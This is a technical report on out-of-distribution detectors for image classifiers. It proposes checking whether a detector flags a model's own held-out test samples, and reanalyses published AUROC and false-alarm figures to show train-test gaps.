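# Testing whether an out-of-distribution detector flags held-out samples from its own training distribution

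## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is usually scored

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that checks a machine-learning model's inputs and flags those unlike the model's training data. Suppose a clinic has a classifier that sorts photographs of skin into seven kinds of lesion, and someone uploads a photograph of an eighth kind, or of a carpet. The classifier can only return one of its seven kinds. The detector should flag the photograph so that a doctor looks at it before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another one.

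An out-of-distribution detector can fail by not flagging a photograph of a carpet, or by flagging ordinary photographs of the seven lesions it was trained on. A simple check for the second fault needs only the training and test sets that come with most public datasets. This section explains how detectors work and how researchers usually score them, to show what the check adds.

### Why classifiers answer confidently anyway

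Most classifiers compute one number per class, called a logit, and convert the logits to probabilities with a softmax. The softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 0.976, and doubling all three logits raises it to 0.9996. The formula has no term for "none of the above", and the exponential turns a modest lead into near certainty. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

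*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a very common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number pushes the confidence towards 100%. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear formula inside each. As the input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes linearly at its own rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit. The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves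 that adding one extra class to the network rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. But ordinary classifiers don't have that extra class, and modern models are still overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *One Model, Many Behaviors*.

### Three families of score

A detector adds to the classifier a rule that gives every input x an OOD score S(x), and a threshold τ. It flags x if S(x) is above τ. In this report, a higher score means "more likely out-of-distribution". Many papers use the opposite convention, so some of the formulas below reverse the sign used in the original paper.

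The simplest family reads the classifier's own confidence. If the classifier gives ten classes the probabilities p₁ to p₁₀, the score is

S(x) = 1 − max(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀).

This is the maximum softmax probability baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. They found that the classifier was 91% confident about random noise, but usually even more confident about real digits. They therefore considered the confidence misleading as an absolute number and still useful for comparing inputs.

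A second family uses a generative model, which learns how probable each possible input is instead of learning to sort inputs into classes. The score is the negative log-likelihood,

S(x) = −log p(x),

an idea that *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) traces to Christopher Bishop in 1994. An input that the model finds improbable gets a high score. This sounds like exactly the right quantity, and it can fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The model rated the house numbers as more probable than the photographs it had learned from. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the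 reversal by entropy, roughly the variety in a set of images. When the OOD images are simpler and less varied than the training images, they can receive higher likelihoods even from a model that fits its training data well.

The remaining family measures distance. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, in the layer just before the logits, and similar inputs tend to get similar features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the features of the training samples, scaled to length one. For a new input with features z they find the k-th closest stored sample, z₍ₖ₎, and the score is the distance to it:

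S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, needs no stored samples. It summarises the training features by one average μᵢ for each class i and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, with each direction measured relative to its usual spread:

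S(x) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ).

Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of an image classifier that shared an architecture and training images but differed in training recipe, and no single detector was best in every case.

For the sanity check, the differences between these families matter less than their shared dependence on the training set. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (Lee and Kang, 2026) points out this dependence in detectors attached to an already trained classifier. A Mahalanobis detector estimates its averages from the training samples, a nearest-neighbour detector stores the samples themselves, and a confidence score depends on them through the classifier's weights. Training a generative model also sets its parameters to make the training samples probable.

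### Training, validation and test sets

Machine-learning researchers usually divide a dataset into training, validation and test sets. The model learns its weights from the training set, and many detectors compute their averages or take their stored features from it. Researchers use the validation set to make choices such as how many neighbours k to use or which saved version of the model to keep. They often use it to set the threshold too. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes the typical choice as the value at which 95% of in-distribution samples from an unseen validation set pass. Researchers use the test set only at the end, to measure the result. When the publishers of a dataset supply a training set and a test set together, the test set is the matched test set of that training set.

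Researchers usually assume that the samples in all these parts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw affects another and every sample comes from the same distribution. Rolls of one die are i.i.d., but consecutive frames of a video are not, because each frame looks much like the one before.

If training and test samples are drawn independently from the same distribution, no statistical test can tell them apart better than chance before the model is trained. Training fits the model to only one of the two groups, so they may then get different scores even though they came from the same distribution.

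### AUROC and FPR95

To grade a detector, researchers run it on in-distribution and out-of-distribution samples and compare the scores it assigns. The most common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random out-of-distribution sample scores higher than a random in-distribution sample.

Suppose four "in" samples score 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, and three "out" samples score 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair one of each. The "out" sample at 0.30 scores higher than two of the "in" samples, the one at 0.60 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.90 scores higher than all four. The "out" sample is therefore higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half a pair.) If the "out" scores were 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 instead, they would be higher in one, two and three pairs, or 6 of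 the 12, and the AUROC would be 0.5. A coin toss would give the same value, so the score doesn't separate the two sets. A value of 1 means perfect separation. A value well below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards, as it does for the house numbers, where Kim and Yoon put the AUROC below 0.10.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand leaves it unchanged. It therefore doesn't show where to put the threshold or how wide the gap is between the two sets. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) illustrates this limitation with invented detectors that have the same AUROC but very different scores.

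Most papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. FPR95 is easy to misread because papers differ in which samples they call "positives".

- If in-distribution samples are the positives, the threshold is the one that lets 95% of them pass, and the FPR95 is the share of OOD samples that wrongly pass with them.
- If OOD samples are the positives, the threshold is the one that catches 95% of them, and the FPR95 is the share of in-distribution samples that the detector wrongly flags along the way.

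The two definitions of FPR95 give different results on the seven scores from the first example. With so few samples, "95%" has to mean all of them. To let all four "in" samples pass, the threshold must be 0.70, but two of the three "out" samples (0.30 and 0.60) then pass too, which gives an FPR95 of 67%. To catch all three "out" samples, the threshold must be just under 0.30, and the detector then flags two of the four "in" samples (0.40 and 0.70), which gives an FPR95 of 50%.

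Humblot-Renaux and colleagues complained about this mismatch in 2023, but two papers from May 2026 still define the measure in opposite ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD samples accepted as in-distribution, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts in-distribution samples flagged as OOD. The AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the positive class and negating the scores leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted.

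In the rest of this report, OOD samples are the positives, so a false positive is an in-distribution sample that the detector flags. This is the kind of error that matters most here. Where a published figure uses the opposite convention, we explain what it counts.

### The standard benchmark and its blind spot

The usual benchmark uses two datasets, A and B, that have no categories in common. Researchers train the classifier on A's training set, then use A's test set as the in-distribution data and B as the out-of-distribution data. They normally repeat the comparison with several choices of B.

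Most image papers now follow the protocol in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). For CIFAR-10, the classifier trains on the 50,000 official training images. Of the 10,000 official test images, 1,000 are used for validation and the other 9,000 are the "in" set. The harder "out" sets, called near-OOD, contain everyday objects of other kinds, while the easier far-OOD sets contain images such as digits, textures and scenery. On this benchmark, *AOE* (2026) reports that the plain maximum softmax probability has an average AUROC of 0.88 on the near-OOD sets and 0.91 on the far-OOD sets.

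Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built one of the harder test sets, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from 655 images in the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with a thousand categories. These images turned out to show something outside all of those categories. With the threshold set to let 95% of in-distribution images pass, every combination of classifier and detector they tried also let through at least 51% of the out-of-distribution images.

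Some detectors are tuned on examples of OOD data and usually tested on other images from the same OOD dataset, which is one way a good benchmark result can mislead. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) held out the entire dataset instead. For a simple linear detector on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.75, because much of its apparent ability to detect novelty was the ability to recognise one particular dataset.

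The benchmark also has a gap on the in-distribution side that has received less attention, which is that it never scores the training samples that shape the detector. Lee and colleagues state that they use only test sets for evaluation in their Mahalanobis experiments. This is sensible because a deployed detector will face new inputs, but it means that every sample in the comparison, whether from A or B, is new to the model.

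A detector might give scores around 0.1 to the training samples of A, 0.5 to the test samples of A and 0.9 to the samples of B. The benchmark compares only the last two groups, so the detector gets a perfect AUROC of 1. But it separates A's test set from A's training set just as perfectly, so its score partly measures whether the model was trained on a sample. If a user looked at the training scores and set the threshold at 0.3, the detector would flag nearly every ordinary input.

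Few published results list training and test data separately, so readers can seldom check for a gap between them. Nalisnick and colleagues do list them separately, in bits per dimension, a rescaled negative log-likelihood on which higher means less probable. Their model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 on its training images, 3.464 on the matched test images and 2.389 on the house numbers. The test images scored higher than the training images, as expected, but only by 0.078 bits, while both differed from the house numbers by about one bit. These averages alone can't be used to determine how well the score distinguishes training images from test images, because that depends on how much the individual scores overlap.

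The train-test check measures whether a detector flags held-out samples from its own training distribution, by treating the training set as "in" and its matched test set as "out". Both sets should come from the same distribution, so the detector should not be able to distinguish them, and its AUROC should be close to 0.5.

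## Comparing the training set with its own test set

The train-test check needs no out-of-distribution data and costs little more than one extra run of the detector over the training set.

1. Train the model on the training set. If the detector estimates anything of its own, such as the class averages of a Mahalanobis detector, estimate that from the training set too.
2. Compute the OOD score of every training sample. Leave out the validation samples, because the model didn't learn its weights from them.
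3. Compute the OOD score of every sample in the matched test set, with the same code and settings. Many researchers randomly crop or flip images during training. Switch these alterations off for both sets, or the scores may differ for a reason that has nothing to do with what the model learned.
4. Compute the AUROC with the training set as "in" and the test set as "out".
5. Draw a histogram of each set's scores on the same axes. Scale both to the same total area, because the training set is usually larger.

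A detector passes if the AUROC is close to 0.5 and the two histograms nearly coincide.

The histograms are necessary because the AUROC can be 0.5 even when the two sets of scores differ in spread. Suppose three training samples score 4, 5 and 6, and three test samples score 2, 5 and 8. The test sample at 2 scores higher than none of the training samples, the one at 5 scores higher than one and ties with another, and the one at 8 scores higher than all three. Counting the tie as half, the test sample scores higher in 4.5 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. But a threshold of 7 would flag a third of the test samples and none of the training samples.

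Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, used the overlap coefficient to measure how closely two histograms match. This is the area the histograms share when each has a total area of 1, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. They trained Glow, a generative model built from reversible steps, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and compared the likelihoods it gave those photographs with the likelihoods it gave traffic signs. The AUROC was only 0.55, but the overlap coefficient was 0.86, so about a seventh of each histogram's area lay outside the other.

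### Two meanings of "overlap"

The train-test check passes when the histograms have a high overlap, whereas Montazeran and Köthe wanted a low overlap because they were comparing photographs with traffic signs.

"Overlap" can also describe a failure. Heavy overlap between the flagged samples and the ordinary test set means that the detector is flagging samples it should accept. Suppose 5% of the training samples score above the threshold, and the test set has 10,000 samples. If the training and test score histograms coincide, the detector will flag about 500 test samples. If it flags 6,000, the flagged samples include most of the test set, and the two histograms must lie far apart.

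The result also depends on whether one counts the share of flags that are wrong or the share of the test set that is flagged. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, pooled the CIFAR-10 test images with the SVHN house numbers and ranked them by their likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10. The 150 images with the highest OOD scores were all from CIFAR-10. A threshold just below those scores would therefore produce only false alarms, but it would flag just 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The train-test check concerns this 1.5%, the false alarm rate. It might not reveal a problem here, because a similar share of the training images may have equally extreme scores.

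### The complexity score of Serrà and colleagues

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) published an early example of the check in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. They wanted to explain why generative models trained on CIFAR-10 give house numbers such high likelihoods. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++, which predicts an image piece by piece from the parts it has already processed. With the negative log-likelihood as the OOD score, both models had an AUROC of 0.083 for house numbers, so in about eleven out of twelve pairs the house number got a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training image. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues found a similar reversal with a newer kind of generative model, measuring an AUROC of 0.105.

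Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed the reversal to pixel statistics. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, and making images greyer raised their likelihood. Serrà and colleagues proposed more broadly that these models give high likelihoods to simple images of any kind. To test this, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew.

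An image's complexity can be measured by how far a lossless compression program shrinks it. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between compressed size and the likelihood of the CIFAR-10 models was −0.90 or stronger. Compressed size alone, without a trained model, gave an AUROC of 0.077 for house numbers, almost the same poor result as the likelihood.

Their remedy was to subtract the complexity:

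S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Here L(x) is the length of the compressed image in bits, and both terms are divided by the number of values in the image (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels). In an invented example, a photograph of a frog has a negative log-likelihood of 2.2 bits per value and compresses to 3.0 bits per value, while the figures for a photograph of a house number are 1.2 and 1.6. S is then −0.8 for the frog and −0.4 for the house number, so the house number has the higher OOD score, although it looks more normal by likelihood alone.

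The subtraction also has a statistical interpretation. A program that compresses an image to L bits in total acts like a very general model that gives the image a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. S is then the logarithm of the ratio of the general model's probability to the trained model's. If S is positive, the compressor needs fewer bits for the image than a model trained on CIFAR-10 does, which is a reason to think the image isn't from CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues expected images from the training data to get low values of S. This helps to detect house numbers, but it can also widen the train-test gap, as a later section explains.

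S raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 with Glow and to 0.929 with PixelCNN++. S did worse in later tests. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reported an AUROC of 0.518 for S with the datasets reversed, so that Glow was trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10 was the "out" set. When Bomatter and colleagues trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a version of S that used PNG compression scored 0.224 on CIFAR-10 and 0.077 on house numbers, both far worse than guessing.

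### The row for CIFAR-10's own test set

Serrà and colleagues departed from the usual benchmark by using the training images as the "in" set throughout. When they added CIFAR-10's test images as one more "out" set, "for completeness", that row became a train-test check. These are the AUROCs for that row and four others, all with FLIF, the most modern of the three compressors they tried:

| "Out" set | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
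|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet (objects and animals) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 (test) | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

They described the values in the last row as "close to the ideal value of 0.5" and concluded that the scores don't generally mark CIFAR-10's test images as out-of-distribution. The description is fair for 0.506 but much harder to accept for 0.618.

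### How far chance can move an AUROC

Even a detector with no train-test gap will rarely get an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the samples are finite. To find out how far it can stray by chance, multiply the AUROC by the number of pairs. The result is the number of pairs in which the test sample scores higher, which statisticians call the Mann–Whitney U statistic. If the n training scores and m test scores behave like independent draws from one distribution, every ordering of the n + m scores is equally likely, and this count has a variance of nm(n + m + 1)/12. Dividing by (nm)² gives the variance of the AUROC, and the square root of that is its standard error:

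SE = √((n + m + 1) / (12nm)).

With one sample in each set, the AUROC is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so it is always 0.5 away from its average. The formula gives the same distance, √(3/12) = 0.5.

Serrà and colleagues held back a tenth of the 50,000 training images for validation, which leaves 45,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The standard error is then about 0.0032, and their four results lie at these distances from 0.5:

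| Model and score | AUROC | Distance from 0.5, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, S | 0.618 | 37 |
| Glow, likelihood | 0.564 | 20 |
| PixelCNN++, S | 0.514 | 4.4 |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood | 0.506 | 1.9 |

Chance alone produces a distance of 1.9 standard errors or more about 6% of the time, so 0.506 is compatible with no gap. It produces 4.4 or more about once in 100,000 tries, and practically never produces 20 or 37. The conclusion about Glow doesn't depend on the exact number of images. With only 1,000 from each set, the standard error would be 0.013, and 0.618 would still be nine standard errors from 0.5.

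The formula covers only the random variation in which images ended up in each set. It doesn't cover how much the AUROC would change if someone retrained the model from a different random initialization. Researchers have to repeat the training to measure that.

Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping: drawing new samples from the existing scores with replacement and recomputing the AUROC many times. Bomatter and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each result in their benchmark. When they used likelihood to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from celebrity faces, they reported an AUROC of 0.496 with a 95% interval from 0.488 to 0.503. The formula gives an interval of about the same width for sets of that size. Bootstrapping also works when the AUROC is far from 0.5, where the formula no longer strictly applies.

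### Statistical and practical significance

An AUROC many standard errors from 0.5 shows that a gap exists, but not that the gap is large. With tens of thousands of images, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. For example, the AUROC of 0.514 for PixelCNN++ with S is very unlikely to be luck, but it means only that a random test image outscores a random training image in 51.4% of pairs instead of 50%. With only 50 samples in each set, the standard error is 0.058, so an AUROC of 0.6 could easily be chance, and the comparison could miss a serious gap.

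It helps to translate the AUROC into a shift between the histograms. If both histograms are bell curves of the same width, the distance between their centres is

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

measured in standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.514 corresponds to a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, which nobody would notice on a plot. An AUROC of 0.564 corresponds to 0.23, and 0.618 to 0.42. Even at 0.42 the two curves share 83% of their area, so Serrà and colleagues were right that S doesn't treat most test images as foreign.

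A detector's user sets the threshold in the tail, where a modest shift changes the proportion of flagged samples most. Working out the number of false alarms from a given AUROC takes a separate calculation. The train-test check has no standard cut-off. On these figures, PixelCNN++ passes with either score, Glow with likelihood is doubtful, and Glow with S has a gap that users should know about.

The Glow result from Serrà and colleagues also helps show how well the likelihood separates training images from test images, which the averages of Nalisnick and colleagues did not settle. Both groups trained Glow on CIFAR-10, and Serrà and colleagues found a small but unmistakable separation. For PixelCNN++, they list average log-likelihoods of −2.20 for the training images and −2.21 for the test images, which is consistent with its AUROC of 0.506.

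### Reading the other rows against the test set

When the "in" set consists of training images, every "out" set differs from it at least in that the model has never seen the "out" images. The row for the matched test set estimates how much of a result comes from that difference alone, so it is a better baseline for the other rows than 0.5.

Glow with likelihood has an AUROC of 0.582 for CIFAR-100 and 0.564 for CIFAR-10's own test images, so most of the distance from 0.5 appears without any change of dataset. PixelCNN++ with S has the same problem on a smaller scale, with 0.535 for CIFAR-100 and 0.514 for the CIFAR-10 test set. In both cases, the detector detects very little that is specific to CIFAR-100. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the detector, since Serrà and colleagues point out that some CIFAR-100 classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

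If the bell-curve assumption holds, the shifts can be subtracted, though the AUROCs can't. For Glow with likelihood, CIFAR-100 lies 0.29 standard deviations above the training images and the CIFAR-10 test set lies 0.23 above them. The difference of 0.06 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.52 between CIFAR-100 and the CIFAR-10 test set. For Glow with S, the same calculation lowers the AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 0.736 to about 0.63, and for house numbers from 0.950 to about 0.91. These are rough estimates, because real score histograms are often lopsided. Anyone who has the scores can compute the exact AUROC by using the test set as "in".

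This affects comparisons between papers. Serrà and colleagues compare their 0.950 for house numbers with other researchers' published figures, including 0.912 for a competing likelihood-ratio method and 0.991 for the Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis figure is based on test images from both datasets. If the 0.912 is too, as is usual, then S had an advantage, and an estimate of 0.91 for S would make the two likelihood-based methods about equal.

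A missing test-set row can also make a trend ambiguous. Serrà and colleagues tried S with three sizes of Glow, and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose from 0.641 for the smallest to 0.685 and then 0.736 for the largest. This could mean that larger models make S more reliable, as they suggested, or that larger models fit their training images more closely, which would raise the AUROC of every unseen dataset, including CIFAR-10's own test set. They give the test-set row only for the largest model, so the table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

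### How often researchers report the check

Results tables rarely compare a training set with its own test set, because most papers follow the usual benchmark and leave the training images out of the evaluation. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) describes this practice, and *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) follows it in all its experiments.

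Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, do report same-dataset rows. Their model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an image into several layers of hidden variables and reconstructs the image from them. The lower layers hold details such as edges, and the higher ones hold something closer to the content. Besides the usual bound on the likelihood, they computed a bound that ignores what the image contributes to the lowest layers, and a likelihood ratio that compares the two. In the main text they write that training and test scores had the same distribution "to within sampling error", with an AUROC of about 0.5. Their appendix lists these values:

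| Trained on | Usual bound | Bound without the two lowest layers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.599 | 0.403 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.485 | 0.411 | 0.469 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.476 | 0.475 | 0.488 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.488 | 0.514 | 0.515 |

Several of these values differ from 0.5 by far more than sampling error. Havtorn and colleagues say they compare equal numbers of samples and use all of the smaller set. For SVHN, that is 26,032 images from each set and a standard error of 0.0025, so 0.599 and 0.403 are both more than 38 standard errors from 0.5. A value of 0.403 would be within two standard errors of 0.5 if they had used only about 70 images from each set. The likelihood ratio, the score they recommend, does much better and stays within 0.031 of 0.5 on all four datasets.

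They don't specify which split is "in" for these rows, so a value below 0.5 could mean that the test images look either more or less familiar than the training images. Swapping the splits would turn 0.403 into 0.597 and 0.599 into 0.401. The two bounds therefore give opposite results on SVHN about which split looks more familiar, whichever split is "in". Memorization of the training images can't easily explain both results.

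Other researchers have noticed a gap between training and test scores without measuring it this way. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) notes that it is hard to make the training and test likelihoods match on the official Glow model, which is consistent with the 0.564 of Serrà and colleagues. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, on the features of an image classifier and plotted training, test and out-of-distribution scores together. For CIFAR-100, the test scores had shifted away from the training scores, and they speculated that the model had overfitted. The AUROCs printed with their histograms are for out-of-distribution data, so they don't measure this gap.

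Other recent papers come close to including this row. Montazeran and Köthe's results tables have a cell for every pairing of a training dataset with a test dataset, but the cells are blank where the two are the same. Bomatter and colleagues tested whether it matters that a detector's reference statistics come from training images rather than validation images. For their CIFAR-10 model, the choice changed the benchmark AUROCs by at most 0.013. That is reassuring about the benchmark, but it doesn't measure the gap between training and test scores. They had already computed likelihoods for the training images to fit two of the detectors, and for the test images to run the benchmark, so adding the row for the likelihood score would have taken one more AUROC calculation.

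## How many ordinary samples are flagged at a fixed threshold

The people who work with a detector see its flags, never its AUROC. Suppose a skin clinic receives 200 photographs of ordinary lesions a day and sets the threshold to flag 5% of them. The doctors should expect about ten false alarms a day. If the detector flags 11% instead, they get 22, and some of them will stop checking the flags. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) calls this alert fatigue.

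A second way to run the train-test check is to set the threshold so that it flags 5% of the training samples, then measure the percentage of samples in the matched test set that score above it. This percentage is the false alarm rate, and without a train-test gap it is about 5%.

### Thresholds set on training scores

Some researchers suggest setting the threshold on training scores in practice too. Serrà and colleagues list a quantile of the training scores among four ways to turn their score S into decisions. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) trained a model that gives ImageNet photographs a likelihood. They set their thresholds so that a chosen fraction of the training images falls outside them, and write that this fraction "also equals the false positive rate". This is true by definition for the training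 images, but it is true for new images only if they score like the training images, which is what the train-test check measures.

The size of the error follows from the AUROC if both sets of scores form normal curves of equal width. Let d again be the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A threshold that flags a share α of the training samples lies z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) standard deviations above the training centre, and therefore only z − d above the test centre. So

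false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(z − d).

For a target of 5%, z is 1.645. Glow with S had an AUROC of 0.618, which corresponds to a d of 0.42. The threshold then lies 1.22 standard deviations above the test centre, and the detector flags about 11% of the test images. Here is the same calculation for all four results on CIFAR-10 and for stricter targets:

| Model and score | AUROC | Target 5% | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
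|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, likelihood | 0.506 | 5.2% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| PixelCNN++, S | 0.514 | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Glow, likelihood | 0.564 | 7.8% | 1.8% | 0.21% |
| Glow, S | 0.618 | 11.1% | 2.9% | 0.38% |

These rates are illustrative. Serrà and colleagues chose not to set a threshold, so they didn't measure false alarm rates, and real histograms are seldom normal. In the bottom row, the detector raises about twice as many false alarms as intended at a target of 5%, and almost four times as many at 0.1%. Mackowiak and colleagues mention 0.1% as the sort of level one would choose in practice.

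The conversion also fails if the curves differ in width. Suppose the two curves have the same centre and the test curve is 20% wider. The AUROC is then exactly 0.5, but a threshold that flags 5% of the training samples flags 8.5% of the test samples, which is more than for Glow with likelihood. If the scores are available, counting the flags directly is therefore better than converting the AUROC.

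The count has a sampling error of its own. If n samples set the threshold, m other samples test it, and all of them are independent draws from one distribution, the standard error of the observed rate is roughly

√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m)).

With 45,000 training images, 10,000 test images and a target rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points. An observed rate of 7.8% would then be nearly 12 standard errors above the target. With only 200 test images, the standard error is 1.5 points, and a rate of 7.8% could be due to chance.

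### Why FPR95 can't reveal the fault

Neither version of FPR95 measures the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold. If in-distribution samples are the positives, the threshold is set from the in-distribution test scores so that the detector flags 5% of the test samples, whatever scores it gives to the training samples. The detector described earlier, with scores around 0.1 for training samples, 0.5 for test samples and 0.9 for OOD samples, therefore gets a perfect FPR95 of 0%.

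If OOD samples are the positives, FPR95 is a false alarm rate, but a user needs the OOD samples to choose its threshold. Neither version of FPR95 uses the training scores.

Tables that report the share of OOD samples detected at a fixed false alarm rate also set that rate in advance instead of measuring it. In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) trained a detector on CIFAR-10 that combines 24 scores. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected 99.3% of house-number images and 54.3% of CIFAR-100 images. They chose the threshold that flags 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and a threshold set on other data might flag a different share.

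Setting each detector's threshold on the in-distribution test data makes detectors comparable, because they then have the same false alarm rate. Otherwise, a detector with a 3% false alarm rate will probably catch more OOD samples than one with a 1% rate just because it flags more of everything. Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, reports results with thresholds set both ways. The task is to find faulty stretches of data, each typically a minute long, from the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, where every false alarm means throwing away good collisions. Wang sets each threshold on clean data from earlier runs, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate, and measures the actual rate on clean data from later runs. To rank the detectors, Wang also reports their detection rates at a threshold set on the later data. Papers on image detectors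 could easily report both.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, set a threshold on held-out data and reported how often it flagged ordinary samples. A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns too high a likelihood to images of house numbers, so they proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

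In many dimensions, a model's most probable output can be one it practically never produces. For example, suppose a model makes images by starting from plain grey and adding independent normal noise to each of 3,072 pixel values. Plain grey is the single most probable image, but the model practically never produces anything close to it, because the noise almost always moves the image about √3072 ≈ 55 standard deviations away. The images the model does produce make up its typical set, and their negative log-likelihoods all lie close to the average, which is called the entropy. Plain grey is outside the typical set because it is so probable that its negative log-likelihood is well below the entropy.

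The test takes a batch of M inputs and computes

S(x₁, …, x_M) = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |,

where H is the entropy. Nobody can compute H exactly for a neural network, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimated it by averaging the negative log-likelihood over the training set. They also tried averaging over images generated by the model, but this usually worked no better and sometimes much worse. For one Glow model, it left the test unable to recognise a set of letters that it otherwise detected in every batch of 25.

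They set the threshold on a validation set because the model overfits to the training set. They drew 50 validation batches with replacement, computed the statistic for each, and took the 99% quantile. Held-out images may have a somewhat higher average than the training images used to compute H, but the validation batches show the same offset, so the threshold allows for it.

The nominal false alarm rate was therefore 1%. The models were trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The table gives the share of batches from its test set that each of three tests rejected. Each cell lists the results for batches of 2, 10 and 25 images.

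| Test | Glow | PixelCNN | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 2%, 2%, 1% | 3%, 4%, 5% | 3%, 4%, 4% |
| t-test against the training likelihoods | 1%, 1%, 1% | 1%, 1%, 2% | 1%, 2%, 2% |
| Kernelized Stein discrepancy | 5%, 1%, 2% | 1%, 2%, 5% | 4%, 11%, 6% |

The kernelized Stein discrepancy compares a batch with the model using the gradients of the log-likelihood. Like the typicality test, it used a threshold set on validation batches, but in the worst case it rejected eleven times as many ordinary batches as intended.

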